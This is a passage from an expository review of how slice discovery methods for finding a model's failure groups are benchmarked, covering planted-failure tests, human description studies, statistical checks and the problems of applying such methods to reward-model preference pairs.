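Groups A and B both belong to the zebra slice. Together they hold 85 of its 100 images, so the slice's recall is 0.85 and the method has covered the slice. Group C belongs to neither slice because it mixes them. No group belongs to the elephant slice, so its recall is zero. The discovery rate is 1/2 and the false discovery rate is 1/3.

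With thresholds of 0.5, group C would belong to the elephant slice and cover 40 of its 50 images. The discovery rate would rise to 1 and the false discovery rate would fall to 0, although the method's output is the same. Precision-at-10 could also be perfect, if the ten highest-ranked images in group C all showed elephants.

A classifier can also have more than one correct list of failures. Suppose it fails on every square that is orange, striped or both, and the four combinations of colour and texture are equally common. "Orange squares" and "blue striped squares" cover all the failures, but so do "striped squares" and "solid orange squares". If the experimenters had listed the first pair as the true failures, a method that returned the second pair would get a discovery rate of zero. Plumb and colleagues avoid this by planting only failures that differ from each other in at least two features.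 Real failures may not differ this much, so an audit may have to choose between equally good ways of dividing them up.

Plumb and colleagues ran four methods on 100 SpotCheck configurations. They then repeated the experiment on photographs from two large collections, COCO and OpenImages, again mislabelling chosen groups.

| Method | Discovery rate, drawings | False discovery rate, drawings | Discovery rate, COCO | Discovery rate, OpenImages |
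|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

The drop in performance from drawings to photographs is larger than it looks, because the thresholds were looser for photographs. Plumb and colleagues lowered both thresholds from 0.8 to 0.5 for COCO, and lowered the recall threshold further, to 0.3, for OpenImages. Even so, the best method missed about half of the planted slices in COCO. They report no false discovery rates for the photographs, because those classifiers may have had other failures that nobody had listed.

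The ranking of the methods also changed, with Spotlight beating Domino on drawings but scoring far below it on COCO. This is partly because Domino uses CLIP, whose training images were probably much more like photographs than like coloured squares. When Plumb and colleagues replaced CLIP with the classifier's own activations, Domino's discovery rate on drawings rose from 0.64 to 0.80. Their own method, PlaneSpot, led Domino on COCO by only about twice the standard error of either score. Domino did better when the classifier had a single, broad failure.

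### Several failures at once

Discovery rates fell for every method as the number of planted slices rose from one to three. They generally fell on COCO too, but this was harder to check because classifiers trained on photographs did not always learn the intended failures, and were less likely to learn narrow ones when there were several. Plumb and colleagues therefore discarded 25 of 90 configurations, then built further sets in which they varied only the number of failures or only their breadth.

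Methods often missed planted slices because they merged them with others. When a method failed to cover a planted slice in the drawings, Plumb and colleagues checked where the slice's images had been placed. For PlaneSpot, 57% of these images were in groups that combined two or more planted slices, like group C above. The figure was between 33% and 39% for the other three methods. The researchers then inspected the ten configurations in which PlaneSpot merged the most. In eight of them, the planted slices were easy to tell apart by eye on PlaneSpot's two-dimensional map, so the clustering had joined failures that the embedding had kept separate.

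A merged group is hard to describe. Zebras and elephants with people have little in common beyond being animals, and "animals" describes neither failure well. Missing one of several failures can also make a repair backfire. Plumb and colleagues cite work in which techniques that fixed a single failure often made others worse.

Narrow failures were harder to find than broad ones, except in Spotlight's results on drawings. In SpotCheck, each extra feature in a slice's definition roughly halves the number of matching pictures, so a slice with seven features has about a quarter as many members as a slice with five. A clustering algorithm then has fewer points to group and can more easily merge them into a larger neighbouring cluster. On COCO, all four methods did worse on narrow slices, such as "elephants with people", than on broad ones, such as "zebras".

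Every method was also less likely to find a slice if its definition included whether the square was above or below the middle of the picture. "Squares in the top half" is as easy to put into words as "orange squares", so a slice with a short description is not necessarily easy to find in an embedding.

All these scores also depend on settings that Plumb and colleagues tuned using their knowledge of the planted failures. In the tuning runs, Spotlight's discovery rate was 0.88 with its minimum slice size set to 1% or 2% of the total weight, but 0.49 at 0.5% and 0.48 at 4%. Although 1% and 2% tied on average, their results differed depending on how broad the slice was, so one model could contain failures that need different settings. An auditor who doesn't know the failures can't tune this way and should expect lower scores.

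### Errors sorted by experts

Planting failures by mislabelling is artificial, and one alternative is to have experts sort the errors of ordinary models. *SliceLens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for models that locate each object in an image. They ran four object detectors and a segmentation model, which marks an object's outline, on about 12,000 images. Experts studied the pooled errors and defined 42 slices, such as baby faces that a detector misses and dumpsters that it mistakes for trucks. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours assigning errors to slices to create the benchmark, called FeSD.

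SliceLens, the method they tested on it, first has a language model propose conditions under which a detector might fail, based partly on a description of the task and partly on captions of sample images. A model that takes both images and text then judges how well each object fits each condition. SliceLens keeps a condition if errors become more common as the fit improves. Its precision-at-10 on the detection slices was 0.73, compared with 0.31 for an adapted version of HiBug, the predecessor of HiBug2.

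*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the same paper, renamed the method and the benchmark and added HiBug2 to the comparison. HiBug2 scored 0.63, which cut GH-ESD's lead from 42 points to 10. However, HiBug2 proposed 3,666 slices, compared with GH-ESD's 102, so an auditor would have far more to read. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that 74% of GH-ESD's descriptions matched an expert's slice, compared with 36% of HiBug2's. The same model had helped to write GH-ESD's descriptions, so its judgements may be biased towards them.

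Wrong descriptions sometimes scored highly. In one slice, the segmentation model drew the outlines of partly hidden airplanes too wide. The best match for that slice was "airplanes with custom paint jobs", with a precision-at-10 of 0.9. "Out of focus person" also scored 0.9, for a slice of people in cars. This probably happened partly because Zhang and colleagues replaced a model's output with the correct answer wherever it had made an error outside the 42 slices. If the only remaining errors on airplanes belong to one slice, any phrase that picks out badly segmented airplanes will score well, even if it doesn't describe the cause.

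*CB-SLICE* (2026) reports a later comparison on image classifiers that shows how much old scores depended on the set-up. One of its datasets is Waterbirds, where classifiers tend to fail on the few birds shown against the wrong background. Zhang and colleagues list a precision-at-10 of 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds, taken from earlier work. In the CB-SLICE test, Domino scored between 0.53 and 0.72, depending on the classifier. The standard Waterbirds validation set does not have the misleading link between bird and background, so the CB-SLICE researchers drew a new one from the training data, where birds on the wrong background are rarer. They also chose the number of slices without using the correct slices.

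Across whole matched slices on Waterbirds, not just the top ten images, only 5% to 24% of the images in Domino's slices belonged to the planted groups, compared with 70% to 76% for CB-SLICE. The comparison favours CB-SLICE because it groups only misclassified images, while Domino's slices also include images that the classifier gets right. Still, a slice whose top ten images look convincing can consist mostly of images from outside the planted group.

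### Failures with names

All these benchmarks contain only failures that somebody could name. Eyuboglu and colleagues defined their slices with existing labels, and said this was how they knew the slices were coherent. SpotCheck's slices are lists of features. Experts wrote the definitions in FeSD before annotators assigned errors to them. CB-SLICE works with classifiers that first predict a fixed set of named concepts, such as a bird's size, and then predict the class from those concepts.

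The same holds for text. In *EvalTree*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated the test results of a language model with known weaknesses. They wrote a list of weaknesses, used a language model to decide which questions tested each one, and made wrong answers more likely on those questions. A method then had to recover the list from the results. Zeng and colleagues explain that they needed simulated results because measuring how completely a method covers a real model's weaknesses requires already knowing them.

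Experimenters need a rule for deciding which examples are in the slice, both to plant the failure and to score the answer, and the rules they have are labels and sentences. If Domino finds 36% of planted slices, that estimates only how often it finds failures that match an existing label. We can't convert it into a share of all failures, because nobody knows how many failures match no label.

Some designs also remove failures that have no name. Eyuboglu and colleagues' simulated classifiers make random errors outside the planted slice, and Zhang and colleagues overwrote every error that fitted none of their definitions. These steps make the scoring fair, because a method can't be penalised for finding a real failure that is missing from the list. But they also mean the tests can't show what a method would do with a coherent group of errors that no expert had managed to describe. When CB-SLICE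 returned slices that matched no planted group, its developers could only inspect them. One slice showed the digit 3 misread as a 2, which is easy to recognise, but a stranger pattern might have looked like noise.

An experiment in *GH-ESD* suggests that benchmarks of this kind lean heavily towards obvious failures. When Zhang and colleagues used only the conditions that a language model had proposed from the task description, without looking at the images, precision-at-10 was 0.62. It was 0.21 with only the conditions drawn from the images, and 0.73 with both. Most of the score thus came from failures that someone with general knowledge could have guessed from the task description. This is useful to know if the aim is to catch ordinary failures with little effort, but a benchmark that rewards good guesses is a weak test of whether a method can find surprising ones.

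Natural failures can also be irregularly shaped. Plumb and colleagues took failures that earlier researchers had found in ordinary image classifiers and located them on two-dimensional maps like PlaneSpot's. Images of frisbees without dogs or people were scattered outliers instead of a cluster. Images of ties without people included a separate group of cats wearing ties. The model's confidence fell gradually for baseball gloves away from a baseball field, and the slice had no clear edge. These failures all have names because researchers had to describe them in order to report them. Unnamed failures may be just as irregular, and an auditor would then have no phrase to help gather the scattered pieces.

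A method that searches a classifier's activations does not need a failure to have a name, so it might find a compact group of indescribable errors more easily than a describable failure that depends on a square's position. Its description step would fail, but the group itself could be correct. Experimenters could test this by choosing a region of an embedding that people cannot describe, mislabelling the training examples inside it and checking whether a method recovers the region's members. The embedding would have to differ from the one the method searches, or the method would have an unfair advantage. None of the benchmarks above includes such a test.

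## Tests with people who describe the slices

In an audit, someone has to look at the images in a slice and describe what they have in common. Most tests with planted failures skip this step. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked people to describe slices from an ordinary model, then checked whether the model did worse on images that matched the descriptions.

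They trained a small network to recognise objects in COCO's everyday photographs and planted no failures. They then chose five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each one, they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four from a baseline that drew misclassified images at random, for a total of 60 slices. The baseline simulates a developer scrolling through errors in no particular order. Every error was a miss, such as failing to detect the giraffe in a photograph of one.

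Fifteen computer science students each described 12 slices, producing 180 descriptions, three per slice. They first saw 40 random photographs of the object, then the top 20 images in a slice, with the errors outlined in red. They wrote a description, marked the images that matched it and rated how hard the slice was to describe. They were told to use a single concept in each description. In a pilot without that rule, people had written descriptions like "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal", which may fit some slices better than any single concept does.

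To check a description, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to rank the test photographs of that object by similarity to the text. They looked through the closest 80 and kept up to 40 that matched. They counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on these was more than 20 points lower than on the 100 photographs closest to the object's name alone. They dropped 44 descriptions for which they could not find 15 matching photographs, which left 136.

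| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions | Average matching images, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant. The p-value of 0.0007 overstates the evidence, because the test counted every description separately although each method supplied only 20 slices. Domino would still lead if all the missing descriptions were wrong, with about half of its 60 descriptions correct, compared with 30% for random errors.

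### Coherent slices with wrong descriptions

Johnson and colleagues found no sign that a description is more reliable when it matches more of the images in a slice. Among the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, the rank correlation between the number of matching images and the size of the accuracy gap was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% overall. Because there were fewer than 90 descriptions, the data are also compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.3, but even then the number of matches would be a poor guide.

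The reason is that coherence and correctness are different fractions:

coherence = matching images in the slice / all images in the slice

failure rate = matching images the model gets wrong / all matching images, inside the slice or not

A coherent slice can still mislead the people who describe it, as the example from Plumb and colleagues of zebras with people shows. Suppose a classifier recognises the zebra in 850 of 1,000 zebra photographs. People appear in 200 of the photographs, and the classifier is right on 180 of those. A method that looks for errors could return the other 20 as a slice. Every image in it shows a zebra with people, so the slice is perfectly coherent, and the classifier's accuracy on it is 0%. The classifier is right on 90% of all the photographs of zebras with people, 5 points better than on zebras in general, but a reader who saw only the slice would naturally report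 that it fails on them. A developer who acted on that report would collect more photographs of a group that wasn't a problem.

A messier slice can lead to a better description. Suppose 12 of a slice's 20 images show zebras at night, and the classifier recognises only 40% of all zebras at night. The description "zebras at night" fits only 60% of the slice, but it correctly identifies a group that the classifier usually fails to recognise.

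Johnson and colleagues think slice discovery methods produce misleading slices because they are designed to return images with high error, which favors leaving out the images in a group that the classifier gets right. Tests like SpotCheck can't expose this problem because the classifier fails on nearly every image in a planted slice, so there are hardly any correctly classified images to leave out.

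Researchers still often judge slices by coherence. Yu and colleagues gave it more weight than low performance when they evaluated MCSD. *CB-SLICE* calls homogeneity the "more informative and actionable" criterion, and favours small, uniform slices, such as ones that separate young blond men from blond men with rosy cheeks. But CB-SLICE groups only misclassified images, so even a perfectly uniform slice doesn't show how many similar images the classifier gets right. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites Johnson and colleagues on this problem and describes a tool that starts from a description and tries to collect every example that fits it.

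### Why Domino came out ahead

PlaneSpot had beaten Domino in SpotCheck. The four researchers who ran the study with people had also developed PlaneSpot, so they had no obvious reason to favour Domino. Part of the reversal is probably because CLIP fits photographs better than drawings. The ranking also varies between tests with planted failures. On dcbench, a set of 886 such settings from Domino's own developers, Yu and colleagues measured a precision-at-10 of 36% to 53% for Domino, depending on the type of failure, and 18% to 29% for PlaneSpot.

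SpotCheck measures how well a method recovers the members of a planted group, even if nobody could name the group from the output, while in the study with people a slice is useful only if it leads a reader to words that pick out a failing group. PlaneSpot searches the classifier's activations, where images may lie close together because the classifier processes them alike, even if a person sees no common subject or sees the wrong one. A region of CLIP's embedding is more likely to correspond to a phrase, because CLIP learned from images paired with text. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require running Domino on the classifier's activations and showing those slices to people too.

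The checking procedure may also have helped Domino. Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to find the test images among the same photographs that the slice discovery methods had searched. If a description came from a region of CLIP's embedding, a CLIP search for that description may return images from the same region, perhaps including some of the failed images that the participant had already seen.

Johnson and colleagues tried two other ways of making the comparison.

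| Images that match the description | Compared with | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the description | Images closest to the object's name | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Closest to the description | All images of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% |
| Closer to the description than to the object's name | All images of the object | 48% | 67% | 89% |

The methods rank in the same order in every row, although Domino's lead over PlaneSpot is significant only in the last row. But all three versions use CLIP, so the results don't rule out an advantage for Domino.

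The percentages are much less stable than the order. Across all the slices, the share of correct descriptions ranged from 37% to 68%. CLIP searches seem to favour clear, unobstructed views. The network recognised 88% of the 100 photographs closest to "a photo of broccoli", but only 58% of all broccoli photographs. The matching images in the second row are therefore easier than the images they are compared with, which hides some real failures. The search in the last row tends to find harder images. In a small trial with five descriptions, the network was right on 30% of the matching images from that search and 47% of those from the ordinary search. So "73% correct" depends heavily on how Johnson and colleagues searched for test images.

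### Different readers, different descriptions

Three people described each of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. They all agreed on only 25% of the slices, and they wrote three different descriptions for 30%. All three described one of the easy slices as broccoli on pizza.

These figures probably understate the disagreement. Two annotators judged whether each pair of descriptions meant the same thing, and Johnson and colleagues counted a pair as the same if either annotator thought so. At least one annotator accepted 48 of the 120 pairs, but both accepted only 26.

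Even an agreed phrase leaves room for interpretation. For "a photo of people feeding a giraffe", Johnson and colleagues had to decide whether to count pictures of people standing next to a giraffe that was eating. They counted a picture if it included a person and either the person was holding food or the giraffe had food in its mouth. A different rule would have selected different images and might have given a different accuracy. They mention a harder case, stop signs "far away from the camera", where the phrase doesn't specify a distance.

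An audit with one reader per slice will therefore record only one of several possible descriptions, with no sign that another reader would have written a different one. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could discuss the competing descriptions. The team could also test each description on new images, since not all of them will identify a group on which the model does badly.

The study has limits besides the image search. The participants knew machine learning but had no expertise in the subject, which hardly matters for giraffes but would for X-rays. Clinicians might see a pattern that students miss, or reject a false one sooner. The participants also saw only 20 images per slice and could not look up others. Several asked for more examples, and one wanted to retrieve other images to check how good the description was.

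### Testing a description while writing it

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) presents AdaVision, a tool that lets people test a vision model on slices they describe. A user types a phrase such as "stop sign", and CLIP retrieves matching images from a collection of five billion. The user marks some of them as passed, failed or off-topic. The next search retrieves images similar to both the phrase and the failures found so far. The user can change the phrase at any point, and GPT-3 suggests others to try.

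Forty people used AdaVision for 15 to 20 minutes and also spent a session with a simpler version that searched only for the phrase. They found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision. Twelve people found at least two distinct problems with AdaVision, compared with one using the simpler version. One problem was that a strong classifier associated kitchen countertops with microwaves and reported microwaves that weren't there. An object detector missed stop signs partly covered in snow.

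Gao and colleagues then compared AdaVision's descriptions with ones that Domino had generated automatically. A language model wrote some of Domino's descriptions by filling in templates, and a captioning model wrote others by describing the images. Of the template descriptions, 61.6% made no sense or failed to mention the object in question, compared with 33.3% of the captions. For a slice of lemon images, one caption was "three oranges and an apple on a white background".

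Gao and colleagues set these aside and tested the remaining descriptions on new images, using the first 50 that matched each one. The table shows how often two classifiers failed.

| Source of the description | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Object's name alone | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino with templates | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino with captions | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

One caption from Domino described a woman sitting on a chair and holding a broom. The group is coherent, but the classifier, ViT-H/14, doesn't usually fail on it, with errors on only 10% of new images that matched the caption. That is well above the 1.3% average for the objects' names alone, so the caption may point to something that makes brooms harder to recognise.

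The comparison favours AdaVision in some ways. Its users searched the same collection that supplied the test images, although Gao and colleagues excluded images that the users had already seen. The test also used the five descriptions per object that had produced the most failures. Domino had only the ordinary validation images, on which ViT-H/14 made few mistakes. AdaVision's descriptions also helped repair the model. After Gao and colleagues trained ViT-H/14 on 600 images that fitted the descriptions, its accuracy on new matching images rose from 72.6% to 91.2%. Training on the same number of ordinary images of the objects raised it to 82.5%.

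### When a language model writes the description

Today's language models would produce far fewer nonsensical phrases than the systems Gao and colleagues tested in 2022, but better writing doesn't solve the zebra problem. A model given only the 20 failures has no more evidence about the other 180 photographs than a person given the same 20, and a fluent description may make the mistake harder to notice.

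Showing the model successes as well as failures, and counting both when scoring its hypotheses, does help. *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis* (2026) uses a language model to propose which mathematical concepts and skills are associated with another model's failures. A hypothesis's score is the share of problems whose outcomes fit it, so if it links a concept to failure, every problem with that concept that the other model solved counts against it. By this measure, "fails on zebras with people" would be wrong on 180 of the 200 relevant photographs.

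Hypotheses scored best when the list of concepts was fairly broad, and worse when it was broader or more detailed. The researchers kept the fifteen best hypotheses for each setup. Some of these probably scored well partly by luck, because the researchers selected them using the same data they used to score them.

Other studies measure people's opinions of the descriptions. *CLEAR* (2025) presents a tool that identifies recurring problems in a language model's answers, and its user study includes questions about how much participants trust the output. Trust affects whether people will use the tool, but it is weak evidence that the descriptions are correct. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, the students found PlaneSpot's slices much easier to describe than random errors, but their descriptions were not significantly more likely to be correct.

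Zhang and colleagues' GH-ESD relies on a list of conditions proposed by a language model, and they warn that such a list may be incomplete. They expect slice discovery at scale to need closer cooperation between algorithms and people.

### Descriptions that fit by chance

A description can also pass a check by luck. Suppose a network recognises 80% of giraffes but only 70% of giraffes near water, a true gap of 10 points. If Johnson and colleagues found only 15 matching images, they would measure a gap of more than 20 points, and so count the description as correct, about one time in five.

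The risk grows with the number of descriptions. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a procedure called JANUS for deciding which ones to report. It starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, and splits the data in half or nearly so. In the first part, it compares the error rates of examples with and without each property. It then shuffles the yes and no labels among the examples to create decoys, which can differ in error rate only by chance. For a threshold τ, the estimated share of false findings is

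(L / K) × D(τ) / R(τ)

where L is the number of real properties, K is the number of decoys, and R(τ) and D(τ) count the real properties and decoys whose error rates differ by at least τ. With 10 properties and 200 decoys, if four of each pass, the estimate is (10 / 200) × 4 / 4, or 5%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps the estimate at or below 10%. It then checks the surviving properties on the second part of the data, where the difference must go in the same direction and be at least 10 points.

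Repantis and colleagues tested this on 160 questions that asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from 2025, to find codes in linked tables. The model failed 65% of the questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the rest. JANUS confirmed six properties, but five of them involved the long chain and so amount to one finding. A standard correction for multiple comparisons selected the same six and raised fewer false alarms in simulations.

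On samples from two public benchmarks, JANUS confirmed none of the 7 properties tested on one and none of the 41 tested on the other. This is weak evidence that no failures exist, because the samples contained only 150 and 115 questions. In simulations with samples of those sizes, JANUS confirmed a true difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. For JANUS to confirm a difference 80% of the time, it had to be about 36 points in the larger sample and 46 in the smaller one.

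## Moving from labelled images to preference pairs over text

Slice discovery methods mostly assume the setup of image classification, where the model gives each image one label that is right or wrong. Researchers who have tried these methods on text have usually kept this setup, with one label per text. An error by a reward model involves more parts: a prompt, two answers and a reference that marks one answer as better.

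### Tests on single texts

The broadest test of slice discovery on text is DEIM, a benchmark that Hua, Jin and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Discover, Explain, Improve* along with their own method, Edisa. They trained three language models (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, all tiny by current standards) on nine classification tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is grammatical.

Edisa is a mixture model like Domino's, but it also records how wrong the classifier was by subtracting the predicted probabilities from the true label. If a sentence is ungrammatical and the classifier gives "ungrammatical" a probability of 0.1, the result is (0.9, −0.9). With a probability of 0.4 it is (0.6, −0.6), a milder version of the same error. Clusters where the classifier has low accuracy become failure slices, and Edisa can assign new, unlabelled texts to them.

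Hua and colleagues checked what share of the new texts in these slices the classifier got wrong. For BERT, the average was 63% with Edisa and 51% with Domino. Taking the texts on which BERT was least confident also gave 51%, so Domino's clustering added nothing here. ELECTRA made fewer errors, and both methods did worse on it. On the grammar task, Edisa flagged only six sentences for ELECTRA, which had misclassified three of them. A method that learns from errors has fewer examples to learn from as models improve, which would also be a problem with a strong reward model.

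They also tested whether slices matched features that people can name. They took texts that a classifier got wrong and that shared one feature, such as negation, and mixed them with an equal number of random texts. Edisa put 59% of the target texts into failure slices and Domino put 54%, but only 19% of the texts in each method's slices were targets. This is puzzling, because about half of each mixture was targets, so picking texts at random should give a higher percentage. I would trust the comparison between the methods, which is close to a tie, more than the absolute percentages.

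SemSlicer, from *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, turns a slice description such as "Muslim" into a yes-or-no question. In the usual setup, a strong language model answers the question for eight sample texts, and a cheaper model uses those answers as examples to label the whole dataset. The researchers tested this on 26 slices whose members were already known. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 71.6% for the best automatic setup and 75.9% when a person helped write the question.

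This was accurate enough to find weak slices. Classifiers did significantly worse on seven of the 26 slices, and the automatic setup identified all seven, with one false alarm. Some of SemSlicer's apparent mistakes were actually the annotators' mistakes. The researchers read 40 comments that SemSlicer had placed in a slice but the annotators had not, and decided that 24 belonged there. Annotators had missed indirect cues, such as the word "scripture" in a comment about Christians.

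SemSlicer can only check a description that somebody already has, and the first description may not be the right one. One researcher used it to search for texts about gender and got many that merely contained gendered pronouns. The researcher then realised that the interesting texts were about power imbalances, and searching for those returned mostly suitable examples.

People can also help without supplying a phrase. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) proposes an algorithm in which a person labels one example at a time as inside or outside the slice. The most effective versions select the examples whose membership is most uncertain. In experiments on toxic comments, which used existing labels instead of a person's answers, 2% to 10% of the membership labels were enough for competitive accuracy on several slices. For a slice based on the reaction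 "disagree", a small neural network reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of 12,504 labels.

This could suit failures that people recognise but cannot name, though the experiments don't show that because every slice had already been named. The accuracy figures also measure only membership of the slice, not whether a toxicity classifier fails on it.

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model instead of embeddings to group failures. In ErrorMap, the model reads each wrong answer, identifies the first major mistake and gives it a short label. Further passes merge the labels into categories. About 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets yielded 17 categories, such as "computation error" and "missing required element", which covered 95.2% of the failures. A judge model choosing between a failure's assigned category and a random alternative picked the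 assigned one 92% of the time. Both tests are easy to pass, since a category like "logical reasoning error" fits a great many failures and a random alternative is often obviously wrong.

ErrorMap sorts only mistakes, so its categories contain no correct answers and can't be used to calculate a failure rate. It also can't be applied unchanged to an ordinary reward model, because Ashury-Tahan and colleagues restricted it to tasks where the output contains enough explanation to diagnose the mistake, and a reward model outputs a single number.

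*ProbeAgent* (2026) deals more carefully with failures that are hard to describe. It links failures of AI agents by text similarity, uses a judge model to check the doubtful links, and splits the result into dense groups. It accepts a description only if the description includes the failures it should and excludes the others. If no description passes, the group remains unresolved. An auditor then at least knows that an unnamed group exists, whereas the methods tested by Csurka and colleagues attached three sentences to every cluster, even when the sentences fitted badly.

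### What exists for reward models

Nobody seems to have published a test of a clustering-based slice discovery method on a reward model's errors. The closest work is on language models that judge search results. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (Mohtadi and Demartini, 2026) compares about 20,600 human judgments of whether a document was relevant to a search query with the judgments of four language models, to find where they disagree.

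They embedded each query together with one document, clustered the results, and then compared the human and model labels inside each cluster. Because the clustering came before the comparison, the clusters keep the cases that the model gets right and so avoid the problem with the zebra slice, which contained only failures. Disagreement was concentrated in particular clusters, and queries with recurring failures often asked for definitions, concerned policy or were ambiguous. Surprisingly, GPT-4o was closer to human judgment on items that fitted no cluster.

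A query with a document resembles a prompt with one answer, so this design could carry over to reward models. But it has no equivalent of the second answer in a preference pair, and it depended on a lot of tuning. Mohtadi and Demartini tried nineteen instructions for the embedding model and kept the one whose clusters best matched the human labels.

Other studies provide parts of a slice discovery method for reward models. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) measures how close a reward model's representation of a prompt and answer is to the centres of named dimensions such as harmlessness. It starts from a list of preferences, so it doesn't discover new groups. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) steers a language model's choice of words to produce good answers that get low scores and bad answers that get high ones. Someone could cluster these failures, but the clusters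 would partly reflect how the failures were generated.

### Prompts, answers and differences

An auditor working with preference pairs has to choose whether to define a slice by the prompt ("asks for medical advice"), by one answer ("contains a table") or by the difference between the two answers ("one is much longer").

Prompt slices are the closest to image slices, because an auditor can embed each prompt and use existing methods. But a reward model's accuracy on a prompt depends on which answers it compares. Sixteen answers to one prompt make 120 pairs, and the model may rank some correctly and others incorrectly. Suppose it is right on 98% of pairs where one answer has a glaring fault and 60% of pairs where the fault is subtle, whatever the topic. If 80% of the cooking pairs are easy and 80% of the medical pairs are hard, it scores 90% on cooking and 68% on medicine. An auditor might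 then report that the model "fails on medical prompts", when the gap would come from how somebody chose the answers.

The right mix of answer pairs depends on how the reward model will be used. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy relative to a distribution of answer pairs, and warns that benchmark accuracy can mislead if the prompts or answers differ from those in training. The answers also keep changing during reinforcement learning, so a slice found among earlier answers may disappear, or a new one may appear.

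If a slice is defined on one answer, it matters whether that answer is the better or the worse one. If a reward model gives a bonus for tables, its accuracy will be high when only the better answer has a table and low when only the worse one does. A slice of all pairs that contain a table mixes these cases, so its accuracy may look ordinary.

Grouping individual answers that have suspiciously high scores can mislead, because Bradley–Terry scores aren't comparable across prompts. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) adds that the offset between whole clusters of preference data is only weakly determined. If every answer to a medical prompt happened to score 3 points higher, medical advice could fill a list of "overrated" answers.

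Slicing on the difference between the two answers' embeddings is the most natural choice for a model that compares answers, but swapping the answers flips the sign of the difference. For example, if an embedding had just two numbers, for length and formality, a pair stored with the longer answer first might have a difference of (2, 0), and a similar pair stored the other way round would have (−2, 0). A clustering algorithm would place them far apart, although both compare a long answer with a short one. If it did group them, their average would be (0, 0), and a naming step that uses the average, as Domino's does, would have nothing to describe.

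One remedy is to always subtract the worse answer from the better one. In the earlier example, the reward model always prefers the longer answer, while people do so in only 70% of pairs. Subtracting this way gives all its errors a negative length difference, so they form the slice "the shorter answer was better", with 0% accuracy. But nobody can tell whether a new pair belongs to that slice without knowing which answer is better. Domino's model of the true labels also becomes useless, because every pair has the same label.

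Alternatively, the auditor can subtract the answer that the reward model rejected from the one it chose. This needs no labels, so it would work on new data. But every pair then has a positive length difference and the accuracy is 70% throughout, so length no longer separates the errors from the successes. The order of subtraction can therefore determine whether a method detects the failure.

InfEmbed's way of comparing errors has a natural version for pairs. For the last layer of a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula, the similarity between two pairs works out as

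(1 − p)(1 − p′) × (d · d′)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the better answer and d is the difference in activations, better minus worse. As with classifiers, confident errors group together, here when the answers differ in the same direction. Spotlight and MCSD need only a loss for each example, so they could also run on pairs, once somebody has chosen what to embed.

### Topic is easier to find than style

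Embeddings seem to capture what a text is about better than how it is written. None of these studies set out to test this, but two contain evidence for it. Hua and colleagues ran Edisa with the embedding alone, without predictions or errors. On two datasets of question or sentence pairs, its slices matched only 12.5% of the linguistic features on their list. The full method matched 50%, as did a version that used only the size and direction of the errors. They suspect that the embedding groups sentences by meaning, which would scatter sentences that share a grammatical construction.

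In the study of toxic comments, a few hundred labels were enough to recognise comments about women or Christians, but a simple classifier hardly improved on the "disagree" and "sad" slices with up to 1,000 labels. Zhang, Wald and colleagues suggest that slices whose comments use similar vocabulary are easier to identify. This matters for reward models because many of their suspected failures concern style, such as flattery or padding, which can occur on any topic.

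Subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's helps, because both answers respond to the same prompt and much of the shared topic cancels out. It probably doesn't help much with grouping pairs by correctness. If one answer names Canberra as the capital of Australia and the other names Sydney, the difference mainly reflects those two cities. If two answers give different results for a multiplication, their difference points in some unrelated direction. Both pairs contain a false answer, but an ordinary embedding need not place their differences close together. The reward model's own activations may do better, because the model is trained to tell good answers from bad ones.

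### What counts as an error

Whether an image contains a zebra does not depend on what the annotator thinks. But to judge which of two answers is better, the auditor has to choose a reference, and different references can give different failure slices.

Human labels are the obvious reference for a model of human preferences, but how reliable they are depends on the question. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), people who rated the accuracy of answers had an average κ of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. People agree much less about tone or tact, so a label for those qualities may record one person's taste.

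Checkable answers avoid this because a program can check, for example, whether an answer contains the letter u, without human judgement. But a program can check few of the things people want from an answer, and an answer can pass the check and still be worse overall.

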